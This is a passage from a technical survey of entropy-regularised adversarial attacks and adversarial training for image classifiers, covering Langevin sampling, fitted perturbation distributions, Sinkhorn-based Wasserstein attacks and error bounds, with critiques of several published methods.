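The Gibbs law gives the relative probability of any two attacks once we know the loss at each. Its normalising constant is harder to compute, because it is the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ over the whole ball of allowed perturbations. For a CIFAR-10 image that ball has 3,072 dimensions, far too many for a grid. Training doesn't need the constant, because the gradient of the smoothed loss is the average gradient over attacks drawn from the Gibbs law, which can be estimated from samples. Researchers obtain approximate samples by reweighting random candidates, running a noisy version of PGD, or fitting a simpler distribution.

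### Reweighting random candidates

This procedure needs no gradients with respect to the input:

1. Draw candidates $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from the reference measure, for example uniformly from the ball.
2. Compute the loss $f_j$ at each candidate and the weight $w_j=e^{f_j/\tau}/\sum_ke^{f_k/\tau}$.
3. Update the model with the weighted average of the gradients at the candidates. To get a single attack, pick candidate $j$ with probability $w_j$.

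Meunier and colleagues' relaxed algorithm and the dual-based algorithm for Sinkhorn DRO both work this way.

The error vanishes as the number of candidates $m$ grows, but a low temperature can make the required number impossibly large. Suppose the loss is linear inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball, all 3,072 pixel values matter equally, and the worst allowed perturbation raises the loss by 1. A uniform draw moves about half of the values in the wrong direction, so its net effect on the loss is close to zero.

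| Attack | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Worst perturbation (one gradient-sign step finds it) | 1 |
| Average under the Gibbs law, $\tau=0.00003$ | about 0.9 |
| Best of a million uniform draws | about 0.05 |
| Best of a thousand uniform draws | about 0.03 |
| Average under the Gibbs law, $\tau=0.01$ | about 0.01 |

Reweighting works well at $\tau=0.01$, where the target attack is almost harmless. At the lower temperature, no realistic number of draws comes close to the target. The method therefore suits low-dimensional problems, such as Meunier and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment.

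### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics moves one candidate uphill and adds random noise at every step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^t,y)+\sqrt{2\alpha\tau}\,\xi^t\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\xi^t$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise, and $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the ball. The attacker starts somewhere in the ball, repeats the step many times and keeps the last point as a sample.

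The one-dimensional case shows why the noise has this scale. If the candidate's position has density $q$, the gradient moves probability towards higher $\ell$ at a rate of $q\,\ell'$, and the noise moves it from higher to lower density at a rate of $\tau q'$. The two flows cancel when $q\,\ell'=\tau q'$. This equation does not involve the normalising constant, and its solution is the Gibbs law, $q\propto e^{\ell/\tau}$.

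At $\tau=0$ the Langevin step has no noise and becomes projected gradient ascent. Replacing the gradient with its sign gives the PGD update for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and a single such step gives the fast gradient sign method.

The cancelling argument applies to a chain that runs for a long time with small steps. The chain converges quickly when the logarithm of the target density is concave, as it is in the linear example, because the density then has only one peak. A neural network's loss usually has several peaks, so convergence may be slow.

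The low temperatures that make an attack strong also make its Gibbs law hard to sample. Suppose two equally wide peaks have losses of 1.0 and 0.9, and the valley between them has a loss of 0.5. At $\tau=0.01$, the higher peak is more probable by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But a short chain climbs the peak nearest its starting point, so random starts may split evenly between the two. To leave the lower peak, the chain has to descend by 0.4 against the gradient, and the waiting time grows like $e^{0.4/0.01}=e^{40}$. At $\tau=0.1$ that factor is only about 55, but the higher peak is then less than 3 times as probable as the lower one.

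### Fitting a distribution of perturbations

A third approach is to choose a family of distributions that is easy to sample and fit its parameters by gradient ascent. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, write the perturbation of each pixel value as

$$\delta_j=r\tanh(m_j+s_j\xi_j),$$

where $\xi_j$ is standard Gaussian noise and the tanh function keeps the result between $-r$ and $r$. Training repeats these steps:

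1. Choose starting values of $m$ and $s$ for an image.
2. Draw several noise vectors and compute the perturbed images.
3. Estimate the gradient, with respect to $m$ and $s$, of the average loss plus $\tau$ times the entropy of the perturbation. For fixed noise, $\delta$ is a differentiable function of $m$ and $s$, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient.
4. Take an ascent step and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, update the classifier on draws from the fitted distribution.

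Without the entropy bonus, the best-fitting distribution puts all its probability on the single worst perturbation, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

With the bonus, the gap formula for the Gibbs law applies, so the best member of the family is the one with the lowest relative entropy to the Gibbs law. It can still be a poor match. Suppose that brightening every pixel by $r$ fools the classifier, as does darkening every pixel by $r$, but brightening some pixels and darkening others does not. This family perturbs the pixels independently, so it cannot divide its probability between the two attacks, and the fitted distribution concentrates on one of them.

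Dong and colleagues used seven ascent steps with five noise draws each, and an entropy weight of 0.01. If the entropy is summed over all 3,072 values, as in their formula, the entropy term would far outweigh the loss at that weight, and the attacks would be little more than random noise. Their fitted attacks were about as strong as PGD, so they presumably averaged the entropy instead.

Fitting each image separately is slow, so they also trained generator networks that take the image and its loss gradients as input. One generator outputs $m$ and $s$. The other turns random noise directly into a perturbation, which allows more flexible distributions but gives no formula for the density, so training maximises a lower bound on the entropy. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, counting an image as correct only if it survives all six attacks in the test:

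| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Time relative to PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 48.26% | 1 |
| Distribution fitted to each image | 86.89% | 50.56% | nearly 5 |
| Generator for $m$ and $s$ | 87.82% | 50.04% | just over 1/2 |
| Generator for perturbations | 88.00% | 49.81% | just over 1/2 |

The gain of about two points depends on the baseline. When Dong and colleagues compared their methods with a PGD-trained network that used early stopping and better-tuned weight decay, the gain under 100-step PGD was 0.2 to 0.8 points.

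Against the PGD-trained network, attacks drawn from the distribution fitted to each image left accuracy at 49.97%, and 20-step PGD left it at 50.03%, so stronger attacks don't explain the gain. The fitted attacks were more varied, however, with an average distance of 1.95 between perturbations of the same image, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starting points. Increasing the entropy generally improved robustness up to a point, then reduced it.

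The supporting theorem justifies updating the classifier on the best distribution as if that distribution were fixed, provided the densities in the family are bounded and do not vary too sharply. Dong and colleagues proved that the tanh family meets these conditions when $m$ and $s$ are limited, but did not prove it for the generator that outputs perturbations. The theorem also requires the globally best distribution, which a few ascent steps are not guaranteed to find.

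### Training on Langevin attacks

In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on samples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to the training data. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) combined Langevin attacks with a limit on the average clean loss. Their algorithm raises the weight on the clean loss while that loss exceeds the limit and lowers the weight otherwise.

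They start from a different attack law, whose density is proportional to how far the loss exceeds a threshold, as under the quadratic penalty described earlier. They present this problem as equivalent to adversarial training, but their derivation caps the average squared density. Under any such cap, the expected loss stays below the maximum loss over the ball unless a whole region of the ball attains that maximum.

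The threshold is hard to compute, so the sampler sets it to zero and targets a density proportional to the loss. In high dimensions, this distribution gives a very weak attack. In the linear example, with a clean loss of 1, exact samples from it would raise the loss by only about 0.0001 on average.

The attacks work in practice because the algorithm uses much less noise than that law calls for. Each step follows the gradient of $\log\ell$ and adds noise of size $\sqrt{2\alpha T}$. If the noise is Gaussian, the target density is proportional to $\ell^{1/T}$, so only $T=1$ gives the law above. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues set the noise size to 0.0001. If the step size was the 2/255 that they used for PGD, $1/T$ is about 1.6 million, and the sampler is PGD in all but name. (They actually draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, and the version in their main text takes the sign of the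 gradient and noise together.)

A chain like this cannot explore the ball, because ten steps of its noise shift a pixel by only about 1% of the allowed radius. Crossing the ball by noise alone would take hundreds of thousands of steps.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, again with a radius of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's predictions under perturbation.

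| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 422 |
| Langevin, clean-loss limit 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% | 421 |
| Langevin, clean-loss limit 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% | 423 |
| Langevin, clean-loss limit 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 421 |

These are better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than the baselines achieved, but there is little reason to think the noise caused the improvement. The Langevin networks were trained with a TRADES-style loss in which the weight on the clean loss was adjusted automatically. With that weight fixed at 0.1, clean accuracy was 86.4% and robust accuracy was 49.5%. When noise sizes between 0.000001 and 0.1 were tested, robustness got worse above 0.0001.

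The convergence argument does not cover deep networks, because it assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and that the attack density is log-concave, and so has no separate peaks. Robey and colleagues offer the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example of log-concavity, but there is no general reason to expect a deep network's output to be log-concave in the image. They also omit the Metropolis–Hastings step, which corrects the error from finite step sizes by accepting or rejecting each move.

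### A mixture of models against Langevin attacks

The same sampler can attack a randomised defender. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, search for the equilibrium of the regularised game with an algorithm called FRAT (fully randomised adversarial training). It maintains a mixture of networks with probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_M$ and repeats three steps:

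1. For each image in the batch, run ten projected Langevin steps on the average loss of the mixture.
2. Update each network by gradient descent on its own loss on the attacked images.
3. Multiply each $w_k$ by $e^{-\eta g_k}$, where $g_k$ is that network's average loss and $\eta$ is a step size. Then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

With $\eta=1$, two networks that start out equally likely and have losses of 0.5 and 1 would end up with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. In the full algorithm, the Langevin attack targets the average of all past mixtures. The image experiments use only the current mixture, which saves memory.

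Xie and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version approaches an equilibrium of the regularised game. After time $T$, the gap is of order $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. The same rate holds for the original game if the temperature is also of order $1/T$. The proof assumes that the attacker's response follows the Gibbs law exactly and that the initial mixture gives some probability to every region of the parameter space.

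The stated rate also requires the parameters to move at a speed of order $1/T^2$, so in time $T$ each network moves a distance of only order $1/T$. The proof therefore relies almost entirely on reweighting the networks in the initial mixture. The image experiments instead train two to four networks by gradient descent.

They tested the mixtures on CIFAR-10 with two adapted versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

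| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under both attacks | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, PGD | 80.6% | 47.6% | 0.72 |
| FRAT, two networks | 81.1% | 48.5% | 1.50 |
| FRAT, four networks | 81.6% | 49.4% | 3.19 |

Four networks trained by Meunier and colleagues' method reached 47.3% under the same attacks. FRAT improves only modestly on a single network and takes more than four times the computation per iteration. Xie and colleagues did not test it with ARC, the attack that reversed the apparent gains of an earlier randomised ensemble. The noise level was again 0.0001, so the training attacks were probably close to PGD.

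### Finding the model and the worst distribution together

The dual-based algorithm for Sinkhorn DRO produces a robust model, but recovering the worst-case distribution takes further work. In *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Jie Wang avoids the dual and trains on samples from that distribution, so the algorithm produces both. The transport cost is half the squared distance, and the price $\lambda$ is fixed. The basic version has two loops:

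1. Pick a training image $x$ and set $z$ to $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\tau$.
2. Repeat the Langevin step $z\leftarrow z+\alpha\big(\nabla f(z)/\lambda-(z-x)\big)+\sqrt{2\alpha\tau}\,\xi$ until $z$ is close to a sample from the Gibbs law.
3. Update the model with the gradient of the loss at $z$, and return to step 1.

The algorithm needs no projection because the transport penalty pulls $z$ back towards $x$. Without the noise, the algorithm becomes the method of Sinha and colleagues, which uses a fixed penalty weight.

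The update in step 3 follows the gradient of the smoothed worst-case value, which is the expected loss minus the transport and entropy penalties. Wang writes the objective as the expected loss alone, but the gradient of that objective would have an extra term because the Gibbs distribution changes with the model.

The convergence proof assumes that the Gibbs law satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition under which Langevin dynamics approaches its target exponentially fast. The condition holds for any loss with a bounded range, even one with many peaks, whereas Sinha and colleagues' guarantee needs a transport penalty high enough to leave only one peak. But the bound on the number of inner steps can be enormous, because it contains the factor $e^{12B/(\lambda\tau)}$ when the loss varies by at most $B$. For $B=1$, this factor is about 400 at $\lambda\tau=2$, the setting that Wang used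 to produce sample images, and about $10^{52}$ at $\lambda\tau=0.1$. Real chains may converge much faster, but the guarantee is of no practical use for attacks at low temperatures.

For nonconvex models, the two-loop algorithm needs on the order of $\delta^{-6}$ gradient evaluations to reach a gradient norm of about $\delta$. Dual-based methods can reduce this to $\delta^{-4}$, but only for bounded losses. Wang can drop that condition if the loss has bounded gradients.

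A single-loop version avoids running a long chain for every update. It stores a perturbed copy of each training image and moves it by one Langevin step whenever the image appears in a batch. The paper's introduction gives a rate of $\delta^{-4}$ for this version, but the theorem proves only $\delta^{-6}$ times the ratio of training images to batch size. The theorem also assumes infinitely many perturbed copies of each image, but the experiments use a finite number.

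Wang compared the single-loop sampling method with Wasserstein DRO on small convolutional networks, using $\ell_2$ PGD attacks. On MNIST, the sampling method was more accurate at every attack size. A temperature of 0.1 worked best against small attacks and a temperature of 1 against large ones. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 0.01 improved on Wasserstein DRO, but a temperature of 1 reduced clean accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. At that temperature, the Gaussian noise around each image has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the full 0-to-1 range of a pixel value.

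## How does Sinkhorn scaling produce attacks that move mass within an image?

In the attacks in the last few sections, each image was a single point carrying probability. The attack that Wong and colleagues introduced in 2019 instead moves brightness between the pixels of one image.

The attack divides each image by its total brightness, so that its mass is 1. The transport cost is the mass moved times the distance in pixels, so shifting a whole image by one pixel has a cost of 1. In a colour image, brightness must stay in its own colour channel. This transport cost is meant to cover ordinary changes such as translation, rotation and distortion.

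### Projecting onto the ball

PGD takes a gradient step to some image $w$ and then returns to the nearest allowed image. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, this means clipping each pixel. Here, just checking whether $w$ is allowed means solving a transport problem, and finding the nearest allowed image $z$ is harder still:

$$\min_{z,P}\;\tfrac12\|w-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jP_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_iP_{ij}=z_j,\quad\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}\le r.$$

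An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the plan $P$ has about 615,000 entries, and PGD needs a new projection after every step.

Wong and colleagues add the entropy term $\tau\sum P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$. The plan then has the familiar form $P_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j$, with $K_{ij}=e^{-\lambda C_{ij}/\tau}$ and a price $\lambda$ on transport. Ordinary Sinkhorn scaling knows the column sums in advance, but here they are the unknown image $z$. Setting the derivative with respect to $z_j$ to zero gives $z_j=w_j-\tau\log v_j$, which is enough to find them. Their algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, repeats three updates:

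1. Rescale the rows, $u\leftarrow x/(Kv)$, so that the amounts leaving each pixel match the original image.
2. For each pixel $j$, solve $v_j\,(K^\top u)_j=w_j-\tau\log v_j$. The left side rises with $v_j$ and the right side falls, so there is one solution.
3. Take a Newton step on $\lambda$, raising it if the plan costs more than $r$ and lowering it if the plan costs less. Then recompute $K$.

To save time, the attack lets brightness move only within a 5-by-5 window around each pixel, which leaves 25 destinations per pixel. On CIFAR-10, each projection took 30 to 40 rounds, at about 0.02 seconds per round for a batch of 100 images. The attack runs for up to 400 steps, so a batch could take four to five minutes.

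At $r=0.1$, the attack reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training against the same attack produced a network with 80.7% accuracy on clean images and 76% under attack. The accuracy of a smaller network, trained to be provably robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, fell only from 66% to 61%.

Wong and colleagues also explained why existing certificates did not carry over to this distance. These certification methods give each pixel its own range of possible values and pass the ranges through the network. With a small budget, the attacker can empty almost any single pixel into its neighbours, so every range becomes nearly as wide as possible, even though the attacker cannot empty them all at once.

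### Stronger attacks

The 76% figure lasted until 2020, when Wu, Wang and Yu showed in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that the entropic projection was too inaccurate to test a network properly. They took two random 400-pixel images at a distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 1 around the other. That image was already inside the ball, so the projection should have left it unchanged. Projected Sinkhorn instead returned images at distances between 0.36 and 0.56, depending on the temperature. Lower temperatures gave more accurate projections but took more rounds and eventually caused numerical failures.

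The entropy term penalises plans that leave brightness where it is, so the solution swaps brightness back and forth between pixels. These swaps use up the transport budget without changing the image much. After each small gradient step, the projection pulls the image back towards the original, so the attack makes little progress.

Wu and colleagues removed the entropy term from the projection and run PGD on the transport plan itself. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier on the transport-cost constraint, they can project each row of the plan separately and exactly. They find the multiplier by bisection.

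Their other attack keeps a little entropy but uses it differently. The Frank–Wolfe method replaces the loss with its tangent, finds the best plan for that linear problem, and moves part of the way towards it. Without entropy, several destinations can tie at the best price, and a rounding error can then send all of a pixel's brightness over budget. With entropy, each row has a unique solution:

$$P_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{(g_j-\lambda C_{ij})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(g_k-\lambda C_{ik})/\tau}},$$

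where $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel $j$. This is the Gibbs law applied to the brightness of one pixel. There are no column sums to match, so the search is again over the price alone.

Suppose three pixels in a row have brightness 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss rises by 1 per unit of brightness at pixel 3, and $r=0.1$. The best plan moves 0.1 from pixel 2 to pixel 3.

| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Rise in loss |
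|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Best plan ($\tau=0$) | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Entropic plan ($\tau=1$) | 0.482 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.041 |

At $\tau=1$, the attack loses more than half its strength. It uses part of its budget to move 0.029 of brightness from pixel 1 to pixel 2 and 0.015 the other way. At $\tau=0.1$, the entropic plan is almost identical to the best plan.

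The next table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under the three attacks. For projected Sinkhorn, it shows the strongest result among the temperatures that ran without numerical errors. The ImageNet test used only 100 images.

| Dataset and radius | Projected Sinkhorn | PGD, exact projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
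| ImageNet, 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the exact attack at a radius of 0.005 is about as effective as Wong and colleagues' attack at 0.1. It is also faster, because its search for the Lagrange multiplier usually ended after 15 halvings, whereas projected Sinkhorn needed 79 rounds on CIFAR-10 at the temperature that gave the 65.6%. Each round also took several times as long as a halving.

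Networks trained against the weak attack mostly learned to resist only that attack. Wong and colleagues' MNIST network kept 86.5% accuracy under projected Sinkhorn at a radius of 0.5, but only 0.6% under the exact attack. Even at a radius of 0.1 it kept only 1.1%, while a normally trained network kept 63.4%. Training with Frank–Wolfe attacks raised the accuracy at 0.5 to 59.7%. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.005, it raised accuracy from about 41% to 56.8%.

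The new results also changed the explanation for how the attacks look. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in an image, and attributed this to the distance. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect by raising the temperature. At a high temperature, the entropy term makes every pixel spread its brightness over its neighbours. These flows cancel in flat regions, but at an edge, brightness leaks from the light side to the dark side and traces the outline. At a low temperature, the attack moves only a few pixels.

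*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) identifies two flaws in the original definition of the attack. The first is that the definition divides each image by its total brightness, so a dimmed image is at distance zero from the original. Dividing every pixel value by 30 made Wong and colleagues' robust MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test set. The second is that moving brightness can push a pixel beyond white. Clipping that pixel changes the total brightness and can take the image out of the Wasserstein ball. With a stronger attack, clipped images exceeded the allowed distance by 50% on average.

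Hu and colleagues therefore keep the total brightness fixed and enforce the limit on pixel values within the scaling updates. (Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* instead uses unbalanced transport, which does not require equal totals.) Wu and colleagues enforce the pixel limit with a final correction, which weakens their attacks, especially on MNIST. The figures in the table above include this correction.

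Training against brightness-moving attacks has not given much protection against the ordinary changes that motivated the distance. Hu and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network did resist blurring, with 69.5% accuracy under a mild blur compared with 35.1% for a standard network. But on MNIST, when the digits were rotated by 20 degrees, the standard network had 91.9% accuracy and the robust one 79.1%. The size of ordinary changes relative to the attacks helps to explain this. Shifting an image by one pixel moves it a distance of 1, which is 200 times the radius at which the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had already fallen from 82.6% to 56.8%.

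### Partial Sinkhorn

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, combine brightness transport with an average budget over the dataset. They start from the distributional attacker and simplify the problem by giving each image $x_i$ a single destination $v_i$. They then "lift" the problem, which means adding a transport plan $P_i$ between the pixels of $x_i$ and those of $v_i$:

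$$\max_{v,P}\;\frac1n\sum_i\ell(v_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\langle P_i,C\rangle\le\rho,\quad P_i\mathbf 1=x_i,\quad P_i^\top\mathbf 1=v_i.$$

Here $\langle P_i,C\rangle$ is the transport cost of plan $P_i$, and the last two conditions fix its row and column sums. Adding an entropy term and changing the sign turns this into minimising

$$\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_i\sum_{j,k}P_{i,jk}\log P_{i,jk}-\frac1n\sum_i\ell(v_i).$$

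If the loss is convex in the input, this is one convex function minus another. A standard method for such problems, the convex–concave procedure, replaces the subtracted function with its tangent and solves the convex problem that remains. Partial Sinkhorn applies it as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each current image $v_i$.
2. Fill in each row of each plan with the exponential formula from the Frank–Wolfe attack, using one price $\lambda$ for all the images.
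3. Adjust $\lambda$ by Newton steps, refilling the rows each time, until the plans use the whole budget.
4. Set each $v_i$ to the column sums of its plan, and return to step 1.

The name refers to step 2, which rescales the rows to match the source image and leaves the columns free. For a single image, this is the linear problem that Wu and colleagues solved by bisection. Wong and colleagues had also described a version of it in an appendix on certificates. The shared budget and the outer loop that takes full steps are new.

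Bertolace and colleagues tested partial Sinkhorn on linear classifiers that separate MNIST digits 0 from 1 and 3 from 8. They compared it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), matching the average total absolute pixel change per image. Partial Sinkhorn reduced accuracy more than FGSM on both pairs when the changes were small, and about as much when they were large. It needed 7 outer and 56 inner iterations on average. An inner loop took about 394 milliseconds for a batch of 64 images on one CPU core. If that is the time for a single inner iteration, 56 of them take about 22 seconds.

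### A distance without geometry

The equivalence between the lifted problem and the one before it relies on a cost matrix that assigns a cost of 2 to moving a unit of brightness between any two different pixels. Moving brightness to the next pixel therefore has the same cost as moving it across the image. The minimum-cost plan leaves as much brightness in place as possible, and its cost is $\sum_j|x_j-v_j|$, the total absolute change.

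In the three-pixel example, a budget of 0.1 now lets the attacker move 0.05 to pixel 3 from either of the other pixels. So although the method uses optimal transport, its distance ignores where pixels are, and accounting for their positions was the reason for using transport inside images. The lifting is also unnecessary in this case, and it adds about 615,000 unknowns per digit to the original 784.

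This distance also gives attacks that concentrate their changes a large advantage over FGSM, which is built for an $\ell_\infty$ limit and changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly matter to the classifier. Suppose two of the 784 pixels have weights of 1 and −1, and all the others have weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Per unit of total absolute change, FGSM shifts the classifier's score by about 0.1, while moving brightness between the two important pixels shifts it by 1. Partial Sinkhorn can also divide its budget unevenly between images, which FGSM cannot do.

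FGSM was the only baseline. Replacing it with PGD under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit would make little difference, because one step already finds the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of a linear classifier. A fairer comparison would use another attack that limits total absolute change, or a distributional attack such as W-PGD. For linear classifiers, the attack can also be compared with an exact solution. The attacker finds the smallest change that flips each image by moving brightness from the pixels with the least favourable weights to those with the most favourable, and then flips the images that need the smallest changes first.

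The printed algorithm also has no step that stops a pixel from going beyond white, although the text mentions projected steps. If the experiments also lacked this step, some of the attacks were not valid images.

### What the proofs establish

The convergence proof requires the loss to be convex in the input. Logistic loss on a linear classifier is convex, but a neural network's loss generally is not. Even for convex losses, the theorem guarantees only that any convergent subsequence converges to a stationary point. No small change to such a point gives a first-order improvement, but the point can still be a very poor attack.

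For example, suppose an image has two pixels of brightness 0.5 each, and moving an amount $m$ between them gives a loss of $4m^2$. With $\rho=0.5$, the attacker can move $m=0.25$ and reach a loss of 0.25. But the gradient at the original image is zero, so an algorithm that starts there doesn't favour either direction. The entropic plan swaps equal amounts between the two pixels, so the image doesn't change and the loss stays at 0.

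Bertolace and colleagues also state an ordering of three optimal values,

$$K\le D\le D_\tau,$$

where $K$ is the value with one destination per image, $D$ is the value for the distributional attacker and $D_\tau$ is the value of the penalised problem. The first inequality is correct, because giving each image one destination is one of the distributional attacker's options.

The second inequality is wrong as written. $D_\tau$ is defined as a minimum of the entropy term minus the loss. The loss is never negative, and $p\log p$ is never positive for $p$ between 0 and 1, so $D_\tau$ is at most zero while $D$ is at least zero. Changing the sign of $D_\tau$ doesn't fully repair the claim. The result is the maximum of the loss plus $\tau$ times the entropy, which is at least $K$, but neither of the cited propositions compares it with $D$.

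The two-pixel image is also a counterexample to the repaired version. A distributional attacker can leave half the probability on the original image and move the other half to an image with $m=0.5$, where the loss is 1. The average absolute change is 0.5, as allowed, so $D$ is at least 0.5. The entropy of a two-by-two plan is at most $\log 4$, so at $\tau=0.1$ the penalised value is at most $0.25+0.1\log4\approx0.39$. The penalised value is therefore not a reliable upper bound on $D$.

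### Does entropy protect the budget from waste?

Bertolace and colleagues give another reason for the entropy term. Logistic loss is steeper for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, so an attacker who follows the gradient uses budget on images that are already misclassified. W-PGD had this problem too. They argue that entropy counteracts it by discouraging large departures from the original images.

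The entropy term contains no information about labels or predictions, however, and it does not reward staying close to the original. A plan that leaves every pixel alone has the lowest entropy of any allowed plan, so the penalty on it is the largest. What entropy does is make spending more even. Consider two images, each with all its brightness on one of two pixels, where moving all of it to the other pixel lowers the correct label's score by 1. One image is correctly classified with a score of 0.5, and the other is misclassified with a score of −2. The slopes of the loss are then 0.38 and 0.88. If the budget allows 30% of the brightness to move on average, the first round of the algorithm divides it like this:

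| Temperature $\tau$ | Moved in the correct image | Moved in the misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 59% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% |

At every temperature, the attack uses more of the budget on the misclassified image than on the correctly classified one. Moving half of the brightness in the correctly classified image would make the classifier get it wrong, and the budget is large enough for that, but the attack moves no more than 30% at any temperature.

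The evidence for the claim is a pair of plots of 1,000 artificial points in two dimensions. With the entropy term, points near the boundary move just across it, whereas without the term, misclassified points move much farther. According to the description of the test, the attacker could move each point by at most 0.1, so moving a misclassified point did not reduce how far the others could move. The plots therefore do not show that entropy redirects a shared budget. The MNIST results don't settle the question either, because they give accuracy but not how much of the budget went to images that were already misclassified. A more direct remedy is the rectified loss that Bai and colleagues used in W-PGD, which gives the attacker no reason to move a misclassified image farther.

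## What accuracy is lost, and what computation is saved, by regularising?

Replacing the attacker's maximum with a smoothed one introduces one error, and estimating the smoothed maximum from random samples introduces another. Lowering the temperature shrinks the smoothing error but makes the sampling error harder to control. Meunier and colleagues bound both errors for the pointwise attacker.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$. Call an attack near-best if its loss is within $\beta$ of the maximum, and let $C$ be the probability that the reference measure gives to near-best attacks. The smoothed adversarial risk then differs from the true one by at most

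$$2\tau|\log C|+\beta.$$

To see why, drop everything except the near-best attacks from the average:

$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{f/\tau}\big]\ge\tau\log\big(C\,e^{(f_{\max}-\beta)/\tau}\big)=f_{\max}-\beta-\tau|\log C|.$$

This argument doesn't even need the factor of 2.

For a mixture of $L$ fixed classifiers and $m$ random draws per example, the bound on the sampling error is of order

$$M\,e^{M/\tau}\sqrt{\frac{\log L}{m}}.$$

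The exponential appears because $e^{f/\tau}$ can be as large as $e^{M/\tau}$, so a few rare draws may dominate the average.

### The calculation for an image

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose its near-best attacks fill a ball of half the allowed radius. Halving the radius multiplies the volume by $2^{-3072}$, so $|\log C|=3072\log2\approx2129$. Reducing $2\tau|\log C|$ to 0.1 requires a temperature of about 0.0000235. With $M=1$, the factor $e^{M/\tau}$ is then about $10^{18{,}495}$, and the bound requires roughly $10^{37{,}000}$ draws per image.

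These are worst-case bounds, and the sampling bound is far too pessimistic. In two dimensions, a disc of half the radius holds a quarter of the area, so one draw in four is near-best. Yet the same calculation gives $\tau\approx0.036$ and requires about $10^{26}$ draws. Meunier and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment worked with 1,000 draws.

Piat, Fadili and colleagues give a more informative estimate in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*. Up to a logarithmic factor, the sampling error with $N$ draws is of order $\tau/\sqrt N$ times the ratio of the standard deviation of $e^{f/\tau}$ to its mean. If the loss is 1 on the near-best attacks and 0 elsewhere, that ratio is at most $1/\sqrt C$ at any temperature. The number of draws therefore has to be several times $1/C$, where $1/C$ is 4 in two dimensions and about $10^{925}$ for the image. Even by this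 lower estimate, blind sampling would never find a near-best attack on the image.

We can also compute the smoothed loss exactly in this two-level example:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Smoothed loss | Probability of a near-best attack under the Gibbs law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000 | below $10^{-400}$ |
| 0.0004 | 0.148 | almost 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.787 | almost 1 |
| 0.000047 | 0.900 | almost 1 |

At $\tau=0.0004$ the attack is already at full strength. The smoothed loss is low only because it subtracts an entropy penalty of 0.852. A large error in its value therefore doesn't imply that the attacks used in training are weak.

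The half-radius assumption is a guess about the shape of the loss and may be too optimistic. In the earlier example of a linear loss to which all 3,072 values contribute equally, the smoothed value comes within 0.1 of the maximum only at temperatures below about 0.000007, yet a single gradient-sign step finds that maximum exactly. A random draw gives only the loss at one point, whereas a gradient gives the best direction for every pixel value and takes only a few times as much computation. This is why PGD and Langevin dynamics follow gradients, and why Meunier and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on ten-step PGD attacks.

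### Lowering the temperature during training

A fixed temperature leaves a fixed smoothing error. Piat and colleagues remove it in the limit by lowering the temperature as training proceeds and drawing more samples to compensate. Step $k$ of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and $N_k$ fresh perturbations, uniformly from the allowed ball.
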